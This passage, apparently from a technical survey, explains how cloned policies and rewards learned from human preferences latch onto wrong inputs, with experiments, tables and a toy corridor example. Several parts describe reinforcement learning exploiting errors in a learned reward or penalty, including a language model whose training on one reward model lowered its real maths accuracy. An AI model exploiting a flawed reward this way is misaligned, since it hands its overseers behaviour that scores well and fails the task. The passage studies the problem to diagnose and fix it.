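A robot can work with the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. Shehab and colleagues note that research has shifted towards computing this set, without any agreement on which member to choose. The set is manageable when the demonstrator is optimal. Amin and Singh describe it with a list of linear inequalities, and each new environment adds more. The robot can then compare policies by the most each could lose, under any reward in the set, relative to the best policy for that reward. It must first put the rewards on a common scale, or the comparison will depend on arbitrary units.

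Suppose the corridor robot still can't tell whether the coin or the right end matters. The gate is open, the coin is in cell 5, and each candidate reward gives one point for first reaching its target, with $\gamma=0.95$. If the robot goes to the coin first, it gets there in 6 steps and reaches cell 21 after 22. It loses nothing if the coin matters. If the right end matters, it earns 0.34 instead of 0.63, a shortfall of 0.29. If the robot goes right first, it reaches cell 21 in 10 steps and the coin after 26, with a shortfall of 0.50 if the coin matters. The cautious robot therefore visits the coin and then walks to the right end.

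This protects the robot only against the candidate rewards in the set, and it works well here because one route does well under both. If touching the first target ended the run, every route would fail under one of the two rewards, and the robot would do better to wait at the gate and ask.

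## Testing which inputs an imitating policy relies on

A behavioural clone does not infer a reward, so it cannot infer the wrong one, but it can still rely on the wrong inputs. The inputs it relies on depend on the network and its training as well as the demonstrations, so the tests in this section start from a trained policy. Some also need a safe place to run the policy, or an expert who will answer questions.

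### How past actions get into the observations

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a self-driving car whose camera shows the windscreen and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts many frames, so the light is on in almost every frame where the driver is braking, and a network can predict the driver's actions well by braking whenever the light is on. When this network drives and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because the car isn't braking yet, so the network doesn't brake. An identical network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to use the view through the windscreen, and it drives well.

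Such traces of past actions predict the expert's next action as long as the expert is in control, including in held-out demonstrations. The correlation breaks when the policy takes over, because the light then shows what the policy just did, which does not indicate what the expert would do.

In the corridor from the first section, the rule of repeating whatever the panel light shows mispredicts the demonstrator's action only at the step when the gate opens. With ten steps of waiting and ten of walking, it predicts 19 of the 20 actions correctly (95 percent), but a robot that follows it never leaves cell 11.

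Longer demonstrations would raise this rule's accuracy further, because it makes only one error per run. If the wait and the walk each took 100 steps, the rule would be right 99.5 percent of the time, but the robot would still never move. A more informative score counts only the steps where the demonstrator switches actions. Each run has one such step, and the rule always gets it wrong. This score takes very little computation and doesn't require running the robot, although for smooth actions such as steering, someone has to decide what counts as a switch.

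### Comparing held-out error with performance in use

The most basic test is to let the policy act and compare how well it performs with its error on unseen demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a case from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the near-photorealistic world of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two policies had the same architecture and saw the same overhead images, but one also received the car's recent path.

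| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse on every measure. The collision counts varied a lot (the reported spreads are 5.72 and 2.55), so their exact ratio is unreliable. Still, choosing between the policies by held-out error would have selected the one that drove worse.

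According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), policies that repeat their last action have low error on both training and held-out data and fail only when they act. This distinguishes them from overfitted networks, which do well on training data but badly on held-out data.

A gap between prediction and performance doesn't prove that a policy relies on the wrong input. A clone that relies on sensible inputs may still steer slightly badly, drift towards the kerb and reach a position that no demonstration covered. The finding that extra information made the driving policy worse is stronger evidence that it relied on the wrong input.

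### Adding or removing the suspect input

That observation leads to a controlled experiment in which two clones differ only in whether they see the suspect input. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues ran this experiment on five tasks: MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One clone saw the previous action, either as an extra number among its inputs or as a digit drawn on the screen. The other saw random noise in place of the number, or a screen with no digit. Both clones had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations.

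The clones that saw the previous action needed far more demonstrations to catch up with the clones that didn't, or never caught up. In Pong, the clone that saw the digit predicted held-out actions better than the clone that didn't, but scored lower when it played. The driving results showed the same reversal.

More recently, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people playing 15 Atari games and cloned their play with and without the previous action on the screen, training eight networks for each game and version. Plain cloning scored lower in all 15 games when the previous action was visible. The drop ranged from about 1 percent in Freeway to 64 percent in DemonAttack. The effect therefore extends beyond three games and artificial experts, but its size depends heavily on the task.

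A policy was relying on an input wrongly if removing that input makes its held-out predictions worse but its performance better. If both get worse, the policy probably needed the input. Past observations are often needed, because a driver may have to remember a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a van. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports, however, that policies with access to past observations often do worse than policies that see only the present.

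Removing the previous action may also leave that information in the other inputs. According to the same work, imitators commonly recover past actions from a sequence of images. The drone policy described earlier similarly switched from relying on its last velocity command to relying on its measured velocity. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) therefore proposed training the network against an adversary, so that the network's internal summary of the past no longer reveals the previous action. The method greatly reduced copying on six control tasks but didn't yet bring a significant gain with images.

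### Setting the input by hand

Statistics on the recorded demonstrations can fail to identify which inputs cause the expert's action, so they can't always replace experiments. A standard test checks whether an input still helps predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. If it doesn't, the input is probably not a cause. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, where two inputs cause the expert's action and the third is the planted copy of the previous action. On their own, the two causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the next action, and the planted input carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, the causes carried only 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the planted input 0.027, so a causal-discovery algorithm would treat all three as irrelevant.

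This happens because MountainCar is deterministic. The previous state and action fix the present state exactly, so the present state adds no information. Many robots and games are at least partly deterministic too. Testing which inputs a policy relies on therefore requires changing an input and observing the effect.

The procedure is to change only the suspect input in a situation, ask the expert what to do in the changed situation, and run the clone on it. In the corridor, the gate and the light give six combinations.

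| Gate | Light | Steps per demonstration | Demonstrator | Clone that copies the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Dark | 10 | Stay | Stay |
| Open | Dark | 1 | Right | Stay |
| Open | Green | 9 | Right | Right |
| Shut | Green | 0 | Stay | Right |
| Shut | Red | 0 | Stay | Left |
| Open | Red | 0 | Right | Left |

The demonstrator and the clone agree in only two of the six combinations, but those two make up 19 of the 20 steps in every demonstration. In either gate position, changing the light changes what the clone does but not what the demonstrator does.

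Inputs that *should* matter need to be tested the same way. If someone moves the coin to cell 5, the demonstrator walks left when the gate opens, but the clone doesn't react to the move. Even a clone that correctly follows the gate would still walk right, because the coin never moved in its demonstrations. This defect comes from the data, so correcting how the clone uses the light wouldn't fix it.

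In causal inference, $P(A\mid \mathrm{do}(X=x))$ is the distribution of the expert's actions when someone sets the input $X$ to $x$, whereas $P(A\mid X=x)$ is the distribution of the expert's actions in the recorded cases where $X$ equals $x$. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a policy that matches the expert's response to every such setting must depend on exactly the same inputs as the expert.

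The test takes minutes when the inputs are numerical. Camera images need more care because an edited image may look unlike anything in the training data, and the policy may react to the editing itself. Rearranging the real scene, when possible, avoids this problem.

### Training one policy for every set of inputs

The tests so far require someone to suspect a particular input. With $n$ inputs, any of $2^n$ subsets might be the right one, which is more than a billion subsets for 30 inputs. Training a separate clone for each is infeasible, so de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act as the clone for any subset.

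For each training example they draw a random mask $G$, a list of $n$ zeros and ones, and multiply each input by its entry in the mask. The network receives the masked inputs together with the mask itself, which lets it distinguish a missing input from one whose value happens to be zero:

$$\pi_G(X)=f\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. After training, choosing a mask amounts to choosing a policy that uses only those inputs.

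One way to find the best mask is to repeatedly pick a mask, run its policy for a whole episode and record the total reward. After each run, a linear regression on all the runs so far gives each input a weight, which estimates how much the reward rises when that input is visible. Masks with a high total weight are picked more often in later runs, and the final mask keeps the inputs with positive weights. Because the regression assumes that each input affects the reward separately, the procedure has to estimate only about $n$ numbers instead of testing all $2^n$ masks.

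The alternative is to ask the expert. The procedure first runs a mixture of the masked policies to collect situations, then selects those in which the policies' actions differ most, since asking about situations where they all act the same would waste the expert's time. The expert says what they would do in each selected situation, and the procedure scores each mask by how well its policy predicts the answers.

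The corridor has four inputs (the cell, the gate, the coin and the light), so there are 16 masks. Suppose that the network follows the gate when the gate is visible and the light is hidden, copies the light when both are visible, and stays put when the gate is hidden. It then reaches the coin only under the four masks that show the gate and hide the light. If the coin is worth one point, the average reward is 0.5 with the gate visible and 0 with it hidden, so the gate has a weight of 0.5. The same calculation gives the light a weight of −0.5, so the procedure correctly keeps the gate and drops the light.

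The cell and the coin both have a weight of zero. The coin's weight is misleading, because the demonstrator wants the coin. But the coin never moves in the trial runs, so seeing it can't improve the results. Trial runs can expose an input that does harm in the situations tried, but they can't show the value of one that would matter only in other situations.

### What the repair achieved and what it needs

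On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes were enough to identify the correct inputs and recover most of the performance the clone lost when the previous action was added to its inputs. De Haan and colleagues compared this method with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to reach similar performance on Hopper. Adding the previous action made no significant difference to GAIL, so it seems to avoid the problem altogether. On the Atari games, GAIL never did better than chance.

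The natural comparison for expert queries is DAgger, in which the clone acts, the expert labels the situations the clone reaches, and the clone retrains on the enlarged dataset. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper, while the masked policy needed far fewer. But expert queries didn't work at all on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for scoring well.

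That leaves trial runs as the more dependable option, though someone has to be able to score each run. A game supplies a score automatically, but people often choose imitation because they can't write down a reward. In that case, a person could watch and grade a few dozen runs, since one overall score per run is enough. The runs must also be safe, even though many of the masks will produce bad policies.

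The method also needs disentangled inputs, where each input describes a separate aspect of the situation. Masking can't separate the gate from the light if every input mixes the two. To test how much this matters, the researchers rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each became a blend of all three. Blending the inputs lowered the final reward from −137 to −145 after 30 trial runs, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries.

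Raw images are not disentangled, so for the games the researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can redraw the image. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. The compression itself reduced performance somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, the repaired policy performed as well as a clone with the same compression and no digit on the screen, while in Enduro the repair only narrowed the difference.

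The autoencoder also let them see what the mask had dropped. In Pong, they randomized the numbers that the chosen mask ignored, then redrew the image. The digit changed, but the ball and paddles stayed where they were. With a random mask of the same size, the ball and paddles changed too.

### The objection that this is ordinary covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that clones get stuck repeating themselves but attribute this to covariate shift rather than a causal problem. Under covariate shift, the mix of situations changes while the correct action in each situation stays the same. In the corridor, the correct action when the gate is open and the light is dark is always to step right. That situation makes up 5 percent of a demonstration but 50 percent of the clone's own 20-step run, because the clone gets it wrong.

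The theory behind this view is older than the dispute. Suppose a clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's situations, in a run of $T$ steps. The first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and spoil up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach about $T^2\epsilon$. If the expert labels the situations that the clone reaches, as in DAgger, the bound falls to about $T\epsilon$, provided that a single mistake doesn't do too much harm. In the corridor, with $\epsilon=0.05$ and $T=20$, these bounds are 20 and 1. The clone that copies the light makes 10 mistakes, one for every step after the gate opens.

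Spencer and colleagues also argue that the clone in de Haan and colleagues' experiments fails because it had too little data or too restrictive a network. The supposed confounder in those experiments is the previous state and action, and Spencer and colleagues could find no relevant variable missing from the records. If the clone sees everything the expert uses, the expert does the same thing in a situation whether it arose naturally or someone set it up, so $P(A\mid \mathrm{do}(X=x))$ equals $P(A\mid X=x)$. Ordinary cloning would then recover the expert's policy, given unlimited demonstrations that cover every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the expert.

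They cloned experts on standard control tasks from 25 demonstrations each, with and without the previous action as an input. On MountainCar, the clones scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, so the extra input did no harm. The expert scored −99.6. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the average score fell from 5349 without the previous action to 4451 with it, but the scores with it had a spread of 1491. They also report reasonable performance when they used stronger optimisation and different networks to repeat cloning experiments that had given other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, weak results.

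These results make MountainCar a poor example of causal confusion. The practical problem remains, since the driving policies and the policies for the 15 Atari games still did worse when given more information. But both cases also involve limited data and particular networks, so they don't refute the objection.

If the objection is right, there should be a remedy that doesn't refer to causes. Spencer and colleagues propose running the clone in a simulator to see which situations it encounters most often, then giving the matching demonstration steps more weight. In the corridor, the step at which the gate opens would count ten times as much, and the error from copying the light would rise from 5 to 50 percent, so copying would no longer be an attractive rule.

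This requires no further help from the expert, as long as the expert has at least occasionally visited every situation the clone gets into. Otherwise, only new answers from the expert can help. Spencer and colleagues prove guarantees for several versions of the method, but they couldn't show a practical gain on the usual benchmarks because plain cloning already did about as well as the expert there.

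DAgger would have much the same effect on the corridor clone. Its first run adds ten steps at the shut gate, which the demonstrator labels "stay", and ten at the open gate, which the demonstrator labels "right". Copying the light is now wrong on 11 of 40 steps, or 27.5 percent, while following the gate is still always correct.

### What would decide between the two accounts

Interaction helps under both explanations, so if DAgger or trial runs fix the problem, that doesn't show which explanation is correct. The explanations differ on what happens with unlimited demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can fail even then if the expert acts on something the records omit.

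Suppose the corridor's demonstrator can see the gate but the robot can't, and the gate opens at a different time in each run. A green light in the demonstrations is now good evidence that the gate is open, because only then does the demonstrator step right. In the records, "right" follows every green light until the demonstrator reaches the coin. But if someone turned the light green while the gate was shut, the demonstrator would stay put. A prediction based on the records would therefore be wrong, and another million demonstrations wouldn't correct it. A clone that bumped into the shut gate once would turn its own light green and keep pushing.

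The easiest check is to compare what the expert could see, hear or remember with what the clone receives. Another is to increase the number of demonstrations and the size of the network. If the clone with the suspect input catches up with the clone without it, the cause was a shortage of data or capacity. If it levels off well below, a hidden cause becomes more likely, though no finite experiment can rule out that more data would help. The 2019 results are ambiguous on this point because some clones caught up and others didn't within the number of demonstrations tried.

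The most direct check is to randomise the suspect input while the expert is in control. For any given values of the suspect input and the other recorded inputs, the expert should take each action as often as in the original demonstrations. A clear difference means the records lack something the expert uses.

More demonstrations, a better network or reweighting in a simulator can fix a shortage, but they can't supply missing information. For contexts that the learner can't observe, *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) claims to prove that interaction with the environment is necessary and sufficient to prevent this kind of repetition. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers the harder case where the hidden context is also distributed differently in deployment. It proves that when the true reward depends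 on such a context, imitation alone can't identify the right policy and may fail catastrophically. A learner that also receives the reward can still reach the best policy.

The objection affects how to fix a failing cloned policy more than how to diagnose it. Setting the light by hand reveals that a policy depends on it, whether a hidden gate or too few demonstrations caused the dependence.

### Shortcuts in large robot datasets

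The dispute over covariate shift concerns shifts caused by the clone's own actions. Recent robot studies have found the same dependence on irrelevant inputs when the shift comes from outside, such as a new camera position. Running the clone under its training conditions won't reveal this dependence, because the clone's actions don't move the camera.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies in simulation. The policies had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes pooled from separately recorded datasets. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different dataset in the collection. The likely reason is that each dataset has its own rooms, cameras and tasks, so the look of a scene largely predicts the task.

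The fault also appeared on a real arm controlled by $\pi_0$, a pre-trained policy that acts on camera images and a written instruction. The policy was fine-tuned on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one camera position and demonstrations of another instruction filmed from a second position. When it received the second instruction with the camera in the first position, it carried out the first instruction. Across the swapped combinations, it succeeded only 20 percent of the time.

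Here the demonstrations fit "obey the instruction" and "obey the camera position" equally well, and more demonstrations of the same two kinds would not have helped. This is worse than the case of the corridor clone, whose data contain one step per run that contradicts copying the light. The researchers then added a third object with its own instruction, filmed from both positions. Each camera position now appeared with two instructions, so position alone no longer determined what to do. Success on the swapped combinations rose to 75 percent, although the new data included none of them. Generating artificial views from the other position, without new demonstrations, raised success to 55 percent.

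Xing and colleagues also measure how strongly a pooled dataset ties relevant factors $u$, such as the instruction, to irrelevant factors $v$, such as the camera position. Take two equally large datasets that share no values of either factor, with $u$ and $v$ independent within each. Knowing $v$ then reveals which dataset an example came from, which is exactly one bit of information about $u$. The entropy of each factor (its variety, in bits) is one plus its average entropy within the two datasets. If $C$ is the sum of all four entropies within the datasets, the shared information as a fraction of the average entropy of $u$ and $v$ is

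$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

With one instruction and one camera position per dataset, $C=0$ and the fraction is 1. With four equally common instructions and four positions in each, $C=8$ and the fraction falls to one third. Variety within the datasets therefore helps by this measure, and it also helped in the researchers' simulations. But the shared information is still one bit, so the camera position still identifies the dataset with certainty. Only overlap between the datasets can change that, and the third object provided such overlap.

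More variety can even make a policy generalize worse. In another simulation, the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 by giving every task its own position. Success on new combinations dropped to zero, because each position now identified a single task. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show which shortcuts a policy trained on the full collection has learned.

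### Finding the demonstrations or inputs responsible

A method that traces failures back to individual demonstrations can help when nobody knows which input to suspect. The first section's example of a robot that pulled a book from under another book comes from *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025). The robot's training set had 120 demonstrations. In 60, the book stood free in front of a white background. Another book lay on top of it in the other 60, 20 with a white background and 40 with a dark one. The rule "pull horizontally if the background is white" picks the right motion in 100 of the 120 demonstrations, or 83 percent. Every test used a white background, so the rule was wrong whenever another book lay on top.

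To find the responsible demonstrations, Agia and colleagues ran the policy 25 times and scored each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in those runs, they used the network's gradients to estimate how giving a demonstration slightly more weight in training would have changed the probability of that action. They multiplied each estimate by the run's score and added up the results for each demonstration. A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely gets a low total, as the horizontal pulls in front of white did. Removing low-scoring demonstrations and retraining raised the number of successes in 25 trials from 11 to 21, the 84 percent reported earlier.

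This finds harmful demonstrations without anyone naming the background in advance, but a person still has to work out what those demonstrations have in common. The failure must also appear in the trial runs, so tests with only free-standing books would have missed it. Agia and colleagues report that scoring a whole dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy, and that the scores can be noisy when there are few runs. Choosing demonstrations for their smoothness or consistency, as some other methods do, barely helped here because it favoured the simpler horizontal pulls.

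Another source of information is where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded their players' eye movements and penalized the network during training when the parts of the screen that activated it differed from the parts the player looked at. The policy doesn't need the eye tracker after training. Across the 15 games, training with this penalty improved on plain cloning by an average of 27 percent when the previous action was shown on the screen and 13 percent when it wasn't. In a driving simulator, the improvement was about 8 percent on both familiar and new routes.

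Across their two sets of results, the gaze-trained clone that saw the previous action still scored lower in 11 of the 15 games than a plain clone that didn't see it. So when the suspect input is known and the task doesn't need it, removing it is usually better than gaze training. Gaze is more useful when the suspect inputs are unknown and occupy a particular part of the image. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not design their method for clones that infer their last action from a sequence of observations, where no single part of the image causes the problem.

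## Testing which features a reward learned from preferences relies on

A reward learned from people's comparisons can rely on the wrong inputs, just as a cloned policy can. The consequences are often worse, because reinforcement learning then searches for the behaviour with the highest score, and some of the highest scores may come from errors in the learned reward.

### How a nuisance feature earns weight

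The first section's formula for the probability that a person prefers stretch $B$ to stretch $A$ is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It depends only on the difference between their total rewards:

$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(B)-r(A))}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds, and an advantage of 3 gives about 95 percent.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, $r=w_x x+w_z z$. The person cares about $x$, while $z$ is a nuisance feature, meaning that it has no influence on the person's judgement. For each comparison, let $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$ be the preferred stretch's features minus the rejected stretch's, and let $p$ be the probability that the current weights give to the person's choice. The log-likelihood of the recorded choices, which training maximises, then rises with $w_z$ at the rate

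$$\sum (1-p)\,\Delta z.$$

With both weights at zero, $p$ is one half for every pair, so $w_z$ grows if the preferred stretches have more of $z$ on average. The update for $w_x$ uses the same formula with $\Delta x$, and nothing in either formula marks $x$ as the cause. As training continues, $1-p$ shrinks for pairs that the reward predicts confidently, and the pairs it gets wrong gain influence. They can lower $w_z$, but only if the data contain pairs in which the preferred stretch has less of $z$.

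In the corridor from the first section, suppose a person compares the cells where the robot ends up and prefers the one nearer the coin. Let $x$ be minus the distance to the coin and $z$ the cell number. The coin is always in cell 21, so moving one cell right adds one to both features. The learned reward's predictions for these comparisons therefore depend only on the sum $w_x+w_z$, and training that starts both weights at zero keeps them equal.

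With the coin moved to cell 5 and both weights at 1, cell 5 scores $0+5$, cell 11 scores $-6+11$ and cell 21 scores $-16+21$. Every cell from 5 to 21 scores 5, so the robot has no reason to leave cell 11. A slightly larger weight on the cell number would send it to cell 21, and a slightly smaller one to the coin. All three rewards fit the original comparisons equally well.

### Three checks on three robot tasks

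Tien and colleagues made the first systematic study of this problem in 2022, using three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. The researchers defined a true reward for each task, trained an expert policy on it and recorded runs of the expert with varying amounts of random action mixed in. They then used the true reward to label every pair among 324 runs, producing 52,326 preferences. They trained a small neural network on these labels to predict reward, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

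The first check is whether the learned reward predicts comparisons between unseen runs. High accuracy rules out overfitting and a network that is too small. The second check is how well a policy trained on the learned reward scores on the true reward. A poor score suggests reward misidentification, but it could also mean that reinforcement learning failed to maximise a good reward. The third check therefore uses the *learned* reward to score both this policy and a policy trained on the true reward. If the bad policy scores higher, reinforcement learning worked and the problem is the learned reward.

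| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, policy from learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success, policy from true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward's score for the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy. A fourth task, the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, shows why the third check matters. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward also did badly, with a true return of 1,237 against 3,447 for the good policy. But the learned reward was 190 for the bad policy and 816 for the good one, so it ranked them correctly. Collecting more preferences would have been the wrong fix, and the researchers expected longer and better-tuned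 reinforcement learning to help.

Outside a simulator, nobody can train a comparison policy on the true reward, but a recording of a competent person doing the task can serve as the comparison instead. If the learned reward scores the robot's strange behaviour above the recording, the learned reward is wrong.

The 52,326 preferences contain only as much information as a ranking of 324 runs, because the labels followed the true reward exactly. Comparing the same runs again would add nothing. Increasing the number of runs from 40 to 324 raised success from 6 to 60 percent in Feeding, but only from 4 to 10 percent in Reacher and from 0 to 1 percent in Itch Scratching.

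For current language models, a reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons is still a poor guide to how well a model trained on that reward will perform. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, using several kinds of learned reward. An ordinary reward model got 67.9 percent of unseen comparisons right, and another, called InfoRM, got 66.1 percent. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 66.9 percent of the problems before this training, 67.8 percent after training on the ordinary reward, and 48.0 percent after training on InfoRM. During training, InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from the model's real accuracy.

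### What the three rewards had learned

The error in Feeding involves an input that should matter. Let $y$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along a front-to-back line, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. Along this line, the true reward falls as the distance $|y|$ grows. Nearly all the training runs approached from the front, where $-|y|=y$, so a reward that increases with $y$ ranks those positions correctly. But ten centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is as low as it is ten centimetres in front, while the learned reward is still rising. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

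In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The learned reward correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of a successful reach. But faster states had slightly higher true rewards in the training data, so the learned reward put a small positive weight on speed. This did little harm at the speeds in the recordings, but reinforcement learning then trained the arm to spin much faster, and at those speeds the speed term outweighed the rest of the learned reward.

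Itch Scratching seems to have failed because the correct rule is hard to learn. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. Neither more data nor a larger network fixed the learned reward, even though the inputs contained all the necessary information. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a run, because the true rule combines many variables that matter only in certain contexts.

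Missing inputs can cause the same failure. In a version of Feeding where the learned reward had no information about the food, the robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4 percent of the time. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted observations succeeded 99 percent of the time. A reward may need an input that the policy can do without, so it is risky to choose the reward's inputs based on what the robot needs to see to act.

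Noisy labels also led to much worse policies, even though test accuracy stayed high. The researchers simulated a person who sometimes chose the worse run, which made less than 3 percent of the labels wrong in the datasets they checked. Some rewards with 99.5 percent accuracy on validation data produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5 percent accuracy that were trained on less data.

### Saliency maps and distances between rewards

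A saliency map shows how steeply the learned reward rises or falls with each input at each moment of a run. In Feeding, the slope for the front-to-back position stayed positive throughout, whereas a correct reward's slope would turn negative once the spoon passed the mouth. Someone who knows the task can quickly spot this error on the map.

The map would have looked fine on an ordinary training run, because a positive slope is correct in front of the face. Tien and colleagues drew their maps for runs of the policy trained on the learned reward, which reached states where the reward was wrong. An input can also matter even if its slope is small. In Reacher, the slope for speed was slight, and its importance became clear only from a second map showing how widely each input varied during a run. To use either map, a person must know what each slope should be, which is reasonable to expect for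 "distance from spoon to mouth" but not for a single pixel or a word in a paragraph.

Changing an input by hand avoids having to choose where to draw the map. A designer can take a recorded state, move the spoon ten centimetres past the mouth and recompute the reward, without training or running a policy. But this only tests the changes that someone thinks of making.

A reward distance measures how much two rewards differ. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) is a reward distance that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy, such as potential shaping. It averages over a chosen set of states and actions, and changing the set can reverse which of two rewards is closer to the true one. A larger network's reward was closer to the true one than a smaller network's on the situations in the preference data (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the situations met during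 reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). EPIC also requires the true reward, so it can compare methods on a benchmark but can't diagnose a reward that was learned because nobody could write down the true one.

The researchers also measured how far policies shifted from the preference data by training a classifier to distinguish situations the policies reached from those in the data. This doesn't require the true reward, but a large shift isn't always harmful. It means the learned reward is scoring situations where nobody has checked it, and those scores may still be right. Removing irrelevant inputs reduced the measured shift from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but increased it from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding.

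Trying to fix this by penalising the policy for leaving the data, with a fixed classifier and several penalty strengths, made performance even worse. The policy exploited errors in the penalty as well as in the reward.

### Perfect and imperfect correlation

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward based only on colour fits all of these preferences. With that reward, the robot may well choose a small red box over a large blue one.

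In this example, the learned reward relies on colour, which is causal confusion, and a reward for size would fit the data equally well, which is reward unidentifiability. Fixing the problem therefore requires information beyond the existing data, either new comparisons or knowledge about which feature matters.

If the correlation is imperfect, the data can separate the two rewards, but the learner may still fail to separate them. Suppose the coin is in cell 5 in one corridor comparison in a hundred, and the person prefers the lower-numbered cell in each of those. A reward based only on the cell number gets 99 percent of the comparisons right. If a network learns the cell number easily and training stops early, it may never correct its errors on the remaining 1 percent. Noise in the labels makes this more likely, because a few real counterexamples look much like a few labeling mistakes.

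Someone who already suspects a feature can easily find out which case applies by counting the comparisons in which that feature favours one option and the intended feature favours the other. If there are none, the data cannot distinguish the two features. If there are some, the reward's accuracy on them is far more informative than its overall accuracy. In the corridor, the reward that depends only on the cell number would have zero accuracy on these comparisons.

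Tien and colleagues found signs that distractors in Reacher tracked the true features only imperfectly. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort of the motors, while joint angles and speeds are distractors. Removing the distractors drastically improved the policy, which performed worse the more of them remained. The learned reward's accuracy on validation and test comparisons also rose slightly. Accuracy wouldn't have changed if the distractors had tracked the true features perfectly, so the data must have contained some evidence against relying on them that the network hadn't used.

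Unchanged accuracy after removing an input is weaker evidence that the reward didn't rely on it, because the correlation may be perfect or the counterexamples too rare to affect the average. Removing distractors also didn't help in Feeding, since the signed distance comes from an input that the reward needs. The correlation there is nearly perfect because the spoon went behind the patient's head in few if any training runs. Feeding needs recordings of the spoon behind the head that a person has judged.

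### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The obvious source of such recordings is the policy itself, but adding new comparisons from its own runs doesn't always fix the problem. Tien and colleagues trained a reward and a policy, sampled ten runs from the policy, labelled every pair that included a new run and continued training on the enlarged dataset. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low and the policies were still poor. Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

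More selective methods pick the comparisons expected to reduce uncertainty the most. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested this on six small grid worlds built to mislead. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, but an agent can get still water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90 percent of the training levels, but this pattern does not hold in the test levels.

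The IMPEC method builds a ranked list of recordings. It picks the recording whose place in the list would reveal the most about the reward, and a person places it by comparing it with a few already on the list. Its position implies a preference between it and every other recording on the list, so a few answers yield many preferences. In a task where the agent has to cross a row of lava, the average return over five training runs was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with ordinary preference learning, mainly because the learned reward matched the spurious goal in fewer runs.

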